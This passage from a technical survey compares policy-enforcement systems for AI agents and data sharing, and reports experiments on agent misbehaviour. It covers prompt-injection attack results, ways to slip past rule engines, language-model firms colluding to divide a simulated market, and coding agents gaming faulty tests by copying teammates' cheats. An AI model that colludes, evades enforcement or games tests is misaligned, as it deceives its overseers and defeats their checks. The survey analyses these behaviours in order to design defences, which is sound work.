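The customer-service results are averages over three models, each of which attempted 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times. Enforcement helped there because FORGE's refusals came with explanations that let the agents correct their mistakes. However, one of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse on airline tasks. In AgentDojo, an agent using GPT-4o went through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times. It completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks with enforcement than without it.

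### Delegation that can only narrow

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) combines history with limits on delegation. Each agent has a scope that lists its permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, as well as forbidden combinations of action types. When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the delegator's scope with the scope of the delegate's role. The delegate gets only the permissions that are in both scopes, but all the prohibitions that are in either. For example, if a planning agent may read data1 and data2 and send emails, and the analyst role covers only reading data1 and data3, then the analyst may only read data1. The planner's forbidden combinations also apply to the analyst.

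A typical forbidden combination is reading confidential data and sending something to an outsider. Muruaga's soundness theorem assumes that every outcome the operator wants to prevent requires some pair of action types. If the policy forbids such a pair for each outcome, no sequence of permitted actions can bring any of them about, because the software refuses whichever action comes second when the first is already in the session's history.

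The theorem rests on three further assumptions:

- **The list of forbidden pairs is complete.** In one test, removing a single pair raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.
- **The software admits actions one at a time.** Otherwise, one agent could read a file while another sent an email, and both checks might finish before either action was in the history.
- **The list doesn't change during the session.** The operator may exempt a pair when the declared task requires both types of action, but has to do so before the session starts, and the theorem doesn't cover exempted pairs.

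Muruaga's largest security test used 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, a collection of attacks on agents, and assumed that the agent attempts every malicious action. The system blocked all 544 data theft attacks, but 60.4% of the 510 attacks that cause direct harm succeeded. These attacks need only one action within the agent's permissions, such as a payment to the wrong person, so a rule about combinations of actions doesn't detect them.

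Another test inserted a malicious action into AgentDojo tasks after the agent's first legitimate one. Across 609 pairings of a task with an attack, the system reduced the success rate of data or money theft from 75–100%, depending on the setting, to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries. Muruaga had to classify actions and list forbidden combinations for each setting, so the results show how the system performs with rules written for the tools at hand. In separate runs, the system lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points if a simulated human approved the actions that needed approval.

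An attacker can still split a forbidden combination across two sessions. Amy's wish about data1 and data2 would also need a finer classification than usual, because accessing either one is normally classified only as "read".

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) introduces MAPL, a policy language that applies the same principle to an organisation's policies. A policy lists allowed resources, denied resources and constraints. A department's policy can extend the company's, and a team's can extend the department's. The software allows only the resources that every policy allows, denies any that at least one policy denies, and applies the strictest constraint. If the company allows 100 records per request and the team allows 20, the limit is 20. If the team tries to allow 500, the limit is 100. A policy can therefore never permit anything forbidden by the policy it extends.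 This applies even in emergencies, for which administrators have to create temporary groups.

MAPL policies can also require attestations, which are signed claims that some step has taken place. The hospital could require an attestation of Amy's consent whenever anyone reads data1, and no policy that extended the hospital's could drop this requirement. The caller's policies and the resource owner's policies both apply, so an institute and a hospital could each restrict Bob without either being in charge of the other. But a missing policy adds no constraints, so Amy would lose the protection of the hospital's policy if the software failed to find it.

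Rajagopalan, who works for the security company MACAW Security, and Rao report that their system made no errors in 174 test cases, which covered nine of the ten risks on a widely used list from OWASP, a software-security organisation. This shows that the software enforced its policies in these cases, but not that organisations will write suitable ones. Their claim that the number of policies grows only with the logarithm of the number of users is doubtful. In a hierarchy where each unit has about ten members, the logarithm gives the number of levels, but each unit may need its own policy, and the number of units grows in proportion to the number of users.

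### Rules that the operating system enforces

Engines that check tool calls can miss what happens inside a tool. If an agent may not run a certain command, it may still run a script that contains the command. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, therefore enforce rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which sees every program that the agent starts. One of their rules stops an agent from saving changes to a project's shared history before the tests have passed:

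```
kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0
```

Unusually for a policy engine, ActPlane lets agents write rules themselves. Zheng and colleagues examined 2,116 statements from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents, and found that 64% were policies about what an agent should do. Software could observe compliance with 83% of these policies. About three quarters of those depended on details of the project or task, such as which command runs the tests, which the agent doing the work is well placed to fill in.

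In ActPlane, a user, operator or parent agent can load rules before an agent starts, and the agent can add to these rules but not weaken them. Zheng and colleagues claim a safety guarantee only for the rules loaded in advance. An agent compromised by prompt injection may write useless rules for itself, so they treat the rules an agent writes only as an aid to compliance. Control is still hierarchical, since an agent can restrict itself and the agents it starts, but not unrelated agents, from which ActPlane isolates it.

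The consent requirement could take the same form, if the hospital had a program that checks for a patient's signed consent:

```
kill exec "analyse" "data1" unless after exec "check-consent" "data1" exits 0
```

Bob could get around this invented rule by opening data1 with a different program. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their own example has the same problem, because an agent could write a substitute for `git`.

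In its developers' benchmark for compliance with project instructions, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as four alternatives, including filters on prompts and on tool calls. In 361 tasks for personal assistants, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it, using safety rules that an agent wrote before the task began. It slowed agents by 1.9% and slowed a demanding test, compiling an operating-system kernel, by up to 8.4%.

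### The engines compared with Slick and JustAct

| System | Who writes the rules? | When does it decide? | How does it handle conflicts? | Does it use history? | Who enforces the decision? | What can an auditor check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | administrator | at each request | `forbid` overrides `permit` | only if the application supplies it | the application | the rules that determined the answer, given the data at the time |
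| SecPAL | resource owner, with signed statements from others | at each request | the owner's query decides | only if the owner records past events as facts | the resource owner's server | the signed statements and the owner's query |
| FORGE | operator | before each action | `Deny` overrides `Allow` | yes, including influence between agents | software around the agents | the record of events and the reasons for refusals |
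| Bounded Agents | operator | before each action | prohibitions accumulate | yes, within a session | a gateway to the tools | a log in which later changes are detectable, except deletion of the newest entries |
| MAPL | administrators at several levels, and resource owners | before each operation | the strictest rule applies | through attestations | checkpoints at tools, data, prompts and stored context | signed operations and a log |
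| ActPlane | higher authorities, and agents for themselves | during execution | agents can't weaken inherited rules | yes, order of commands and flow of data | the operating system | the reason attached to each violated rule |
| Slick in JustAct | any agent | before acting, by the actor, and later by auditors | `error` invalidates the action's policy | no, each action stands alone | whoever builds the system | the complete payload and the agreement behind it |

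The 2026 engines differ from JustAct most clearly in who writes the rules and who enforces the decisions. Each engine has an operator who controls the agents' access to tools, so the engine can block an action. JustAct's agents may have no such operator, and its prototype releases data without first checking permission.

The two approaches can be combined wherever one of the agents controls a resource. The hospital's file server could act as an enforcement point and release data1 only after checking Bob's payload against the current agreement. Judging by the speed of the trial, the check would hardly delay him. Amy could still set her own conditions, and Bob could no longer get data1 from the server with an invalid policy. But the hospital could then refuse a permitted request, and Bob would need some other way to hold it to the agreement.

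## What can and cannot be guaranteed about a peer's behaviour?

JustAct guarantees that all auditors reach the same verdict on a peer's action, but not that the peer will take only permitted actions. If Bob reads Amy's X-rays without her consent, every auditor will conclude that he misbehaved, but he has still seen them. Auditors also can't judge actions they don't know about. If a colleague gives Bob the X-rays on a memory stick, there is no payload to examine.

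The prototype lets agents misbehave and logs everything they do. A separate tool displays the log, and an auditor who selects an action sees who took it, its payload and effects, and how the software arrived at its verdict. The framework leaves the consequences to the agents. *JustAct+* suggests that they could exclude an offender from future projects, ignore its statements, or help audit its actions.

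### What prevention would add

With prevention, a forbidden action would fail instead of merely appearing in the log. According to the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a monitor that does this must gain control at every event that matters to the policy, be able to block the event, and be impossible to tamper with. For data1, the monitor would have to guard every route to the file, including backups and copies on other machines.

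The prototype prevents one kind of misbehaviour, because agents can't act with messages they don't hold. It could prevent the rest by also checking the policy and its basis before each action. But in a version spread over several computers, Bob could remove the checks from his own copy of the software, so they would have to run on the server of whoever holds the data. Any loopholes in the rules would also remain, such as counting a policy as valid because `error` is unknown.

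Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a system and stopping it before it breaks one. Such a monitor has information only about what the system has done so far, not what it will do next or might have done instead. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations always occur at a definite point and cannot be undone by anything that happens later. "Send no messages after reading a file" is a safety property because the first message sent after the file is read violates the rule, and no later action can change that.

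The requirement to take only permitted actions is also a safety property, because a monitor can use the current agreements and the statements issued so far to determine whether an action is permitted before it happens.

A monitor can't enforce some safety properties. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish events that a monitor can block from events that it can only observe. One of their example policies forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can enforce the policy by refusing the login. The hospital's server can likewise refuse to release data1, but it usually can't even observe what Bob does with a copy he already has.

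### Duties and deadlines

Suppose Bob has to delete his copy of data1 after Amy withdraws her consent. If the rule sets no deadline, no finite log can prove that he has broken it, because he might still delete the file later. Schneider's result therefore rules out a monitor for this duty. If Bob has to delete the file within 30 days, the rule is a safety property, and an auditor can check it because the log shows a violation as soon as the time runs out.

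A monitor still can't enforce the deadline. Basin and colleagues explain why with a rule that a delivery must follow every request within three time units. If three units pass without a delivery, the next tick of the clock breaks the rule, and a monitor can't stop time. Researchers have also studied stronger monitors that can insert actions of their own. Such a monitor could delete the file for Bob, but only if it controlled his storage.

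JustAct policies can't express a deadline for the deletion, even though an auditor could check it, because missing a deadline isn't an action. The designers therefore consider the framework unsuitable for real-time systems. An agreement can still make Bob's next action depend on the deletion.

The designers are working on a variant of JustAct in which actions can create and remove obligations. They also want to avoid punishing agents for obligations the agents don't know about. This may be difficult, because messages can arrive late or never. If Bob's duty to delete began only when he learned of Amy's withdrawal, he could avoid it by not reading his messages. Amy would probably need proof that her withdrawal had reached him.

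### Forwarding a confidential statement

In the trial, the hospital gave SURF a statement naming three patients. If SURF had forwarded it to Dan, SURF would still have counted as well-behaved, because sending a message is not an action in JustAct. The hospital couldn't have prevented this by adding an error rule to the statement. Error rules only take effect when somebody uses them in a payload, and SURF doesn't need a payload to send a message.

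The designers would like agreements to regulate communication as well as action, but they don't yet know how to do this without making agents reason too much about what they may send. The rules could also become circular, because an agent might have to send messages to show that it may send a message.

Even then, SURF could reveal that somebody is a patient without forwarding the statement, for example by answering Dan's questions. Schneider shows that no monitor of the kind described above can enforce exactly the rule that a secret must not leak. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the sender would have written if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only what actually happened. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages once SURF has read the file. This would protect the patients but also prevent SURF from reporting any results.

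### Secrecy from the actor

An actor has to check its own payload, so SURF needed the list of patients to confirm that its action was permitted. An auditor would need the list for the same reason. Authors therefore have to expect that anyone who acts on their statement will read it.

The simplest remedy is for the hospital to check each patient's consent privately and then state only that there is sufficient consent. SURF and an auditor wouldn't see any names, but they also couldn't check whether the hospital had made a mistake.

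A trusted third party could handle the sensitive statements. The hospital might tell SURF which action to take and identify the statements behind it without revealing their contents. SURF would then have to rely on the hospital's assurance that the action was permitted. A program on secure hardware could do this instead, reading the complete action and returning only the verdict. Auditors who wanted to check the verdict themselves would still need the statements.

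Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. The hospital could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince SURF and later auditors that a payload met the requirements without showing them the patients' names. Homomorphic encryption could let an auditor evaluate an encrypted policy without decrypting it. Researchers have adapted both techniques to languages like Datalog. Curie, another system for sharing medical data, uses such methods to check permissions without revealing the sensitive information they depend on.

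JustAct does not implement any of this. Somebody would have to translate the policies into a suitable cryptographic form, and the extra computation would slow audits. A zero-knowledge proof also would not show that the hospital's hidden claims about consent were true.

### False statements

JustAct treats every message as an assertion by its author. The software can establish who made a statement, but not whether it is true. Suppose an agreement allows Bob to read any data that a hospital calls anonymous. If the hospital mistakenly calls data1 anonymous, Bob is permitted to read it, and auditors will approve his action even after they learn of the mistake.

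The agents can lower the risk by requiring confirmation from two sources:

```
error if Person reads Data and not hospital says (Data is anonymous).
error if Person reads Data and not surf says (Data is anonymous).
```

With these invented rules, a mistake by the hospital is no longer enough to give Bob access, unless SURF repeats the hospital's claim without checking it. Some claims are also impossible to check. A server's log can show that Bob opened a file, but perhaps only Bob knows whether he has deleted every copy.

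False statements are still attributable. The hospital can't deny having called data1 anonymous, because the statement is on record in its name. The agents can hold the hospital responsible and stop relying on its word in their next agreement, but Bob can keep using the statement until then.

### The search for a permitted payload

An honest agent may also fail to act because it can't find a permitted payload. If Bob can include or leave out each of n statements, there are 2ⁿ possible payloads. If each took a millisecond to evaluate, Bob could try every payload in about 17 minutes with 20 statements, but would need more than 12 days with 30. He might also have to write new statements or ask others for them.

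The crudest method is to try every payload. In PolicyMaker, an extra certificate never does any harm, so Bob could submit everything he had. In JustAct, any statement might contain an error rule that makes the whole payload invalid, but leaving the statement out might remove a permission he needs.

In the worst case, no known method is fast. Suppose there are two statements about each of many questions, such as `q1 is yes.` and `q1 is no.` The agreement forbids using both answers to the same question, and contains many rules like this one:

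```
error if not q1 is yes and not q2 is no.
```

Bob then has to find a set of answers that satisfies all the rules at once. This is the Boolean satisfiability problem, and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Real policies are unlikely to be that complex, and software for this problem often works well in practice. The JustAct paper suggests using answer-set solvers such as Clingo.

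They also suggest that agents limit the search in advance by choosing a less expressive policy language or writing agreements under which few statements matter. In the trial, for example, only a task's driver could define its inputs, so anybody who wanted to use those inputs knew whose statements to look for. If the search still takes too much work, an agent can do nothing and remain well-behaved. This protects Amy's X-rays, but it may also prevent research that everybody would have permitted.

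### Withdrawn consent

Amy can give consent by herself, but she can't withdraw it by herself. Suppose the agreement requires her permission for anyone to read data1. On Monday she states `bob may read data1.` On Wednesday she changes her mind and states `error if bob reads data1.`

Bob can still read data1 with permission on Friday by using Monday's statement and leaving out Wednesday's. If the agreement had a rule that recognised withdrawals, he could evade it in the same way.

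The agents could replace the agreement with one that no longer accepts Monday's statement. If the new agreement required a new form of consent, every other patient would have to consent again. If it made an exception only for Bob and data1, all the agents would learn that somebody had withdrawn. In either case, Amy would depend on the others to accept the change.

Alternatively, consent could expire. Instead of replacing the agreement every week, the agents could keep one that requires consent for the day of the action:

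```
error if Person reads Data and Data concerns Subject and today is Day
    and not Subject says (Person may read Data on Day).
```

This invented rule requires a reliable date. If Bob could supply the date himself, he would choose one for which he had consent. Statements from an official clock wouldn't solve the problem, because Bob could still use Monday's statement on Friday. The software would have to add the date to every payload, as it already adds the actor's name, and the agreement would have to forbid two different dates in one policy.

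*JustAct+* briefly describes a similar arrangement for agreements. Each action carries proof that a designated agent approved its basis for the time of the action. The agents then only have to synchronise their clocks. Nobody can revoke these approvals, and Amy couldn't revoke her dated consent either. If she consented a month at a time, Bob might be able to continue for a month after she changed her mind. Daily consent would reduce the delay to a day, but she or software acting for her would have to issue 365 statements a year.

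Article 7(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to withdraw consent at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. JustAct fits this rule about earlier processing well, because a new agreement doesn't turn Bob's earlier readings into misbehaviour. It fits the requirements on timing and ease poorly, because Amy can consent with one message but must wait for a new agreement or an expiry date to withdraw. This comparison is an inference from the framework's definitions, not a conclusion of its designers or of a court.

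A hospital could still use JustAct and comply with Article 7(3). Its server could keep a current list of withdrawals and refuse to release data1 to Bob even though his action was permitted. Amy's protection would then come from the server. If Bob already had a copy, JustAct's auditors might approve his reading it after she had withdrawn her consent.

### Enforced rules in a simulated market

These guarantees are most useful if agents want to stay well-behaved. Two 2026 experiments tested whether language-model agents follow declared rules. The experimenters wrote the rules in both, and neither experiment used Slick or JustAct.

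In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied collusion in a simulated Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, could make the same two products. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits. In earlier research, such firms had learned to divide the market, so that each dominated one product and faced little competition.

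The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts prohibited collusion and market division and warned that somebody might monitor their decisions, but breaking the rules had no consequences. In the third, a program enforced public rules by checking the firms' output for suspicious patterns, such as specialisation in one product, and responding with warnings, fines and finally temporary suspension from the market. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms could regain good standing by competing properly for several rounds.

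Each condition had 90 runs, divided equally among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing the firms' specialisation and market shares with what economic theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate:

| Result | No rules | Prohibition in the prompt | Enforced public rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
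| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six pairings. With the prohibition in the prompt, the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect of enforcement with a condition for deterrence:

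$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

Here, p is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to sanctions, S is the expected loss from those sanctions, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earned a firm an extra $500 and the program had a one in four chance of catching it, the expected loss from sanctions would have to be at least $2,000 to deter it. Likewise, a correct audit verdict in JustAct won't deter a selfish agent if audits are rare or the penalty is small, much as an AOPL planner may accept penalty points to save time.

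The firms still broke the rules often. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and at least one firm faced a warning or sanction in 81 of the 90 runs. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. In the condition with enforcement, each firm received a notice every round about its own status and its competitor's, along with advice to "diversify across commodities". No condition included these notices without sanctions, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions.

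The program and the collusion score also relied on similar signs of collusion, so firms that learned to avoid these signs could have scored well while colluding in another way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might exploit fixed thresholds, and propose tests with more firms and communication between them.

### Violations that spread

Agents may also take their idea of what is acceptable from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. All the agents had instructions not to bypass tests or write code specifically to satisfy them. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the problem, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass.

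In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. An automated check labelled code that passed the visible tests as accepted, so it also accepted cheats. The following results come from several experiments with one model, gpt-5.6-luna:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| The record contained only honest work | 4% |
| The record contained an accepted cheat | 94% |
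| An audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat | 68% |
| An AI reviewer had assessed the cheat, and almost always rejected it | 34% |

In one experiment, 4 of 68 agents cheated even when the record was empty and they had no example to copy. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, although their instructions still forbade it. Vaid suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission. A cheat visible in the record also showed agents how to pass the test, which may explain why many copied cheats labelled as rejected.

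Cheating could also spread without labels. Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. In a separate experiment, warnings helped less when the record labelled the cheat as accepted by the automated check. With that label, 82% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20% without it.

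Behaviour varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

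If agents in a data-sharing system behaved similarly, a loophole in an agreement could do more harm than an ordinary violation. In the trial, Dan could have read the patient records by leaving out the hospital's statement, and auditors would have approved his action. Other agents might have treated that approval as permission to do the same. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. JustAct allows only part of this remedy. The agents can close the loophole with a new agreement, but Dan's action would still count as permitted when he took it.
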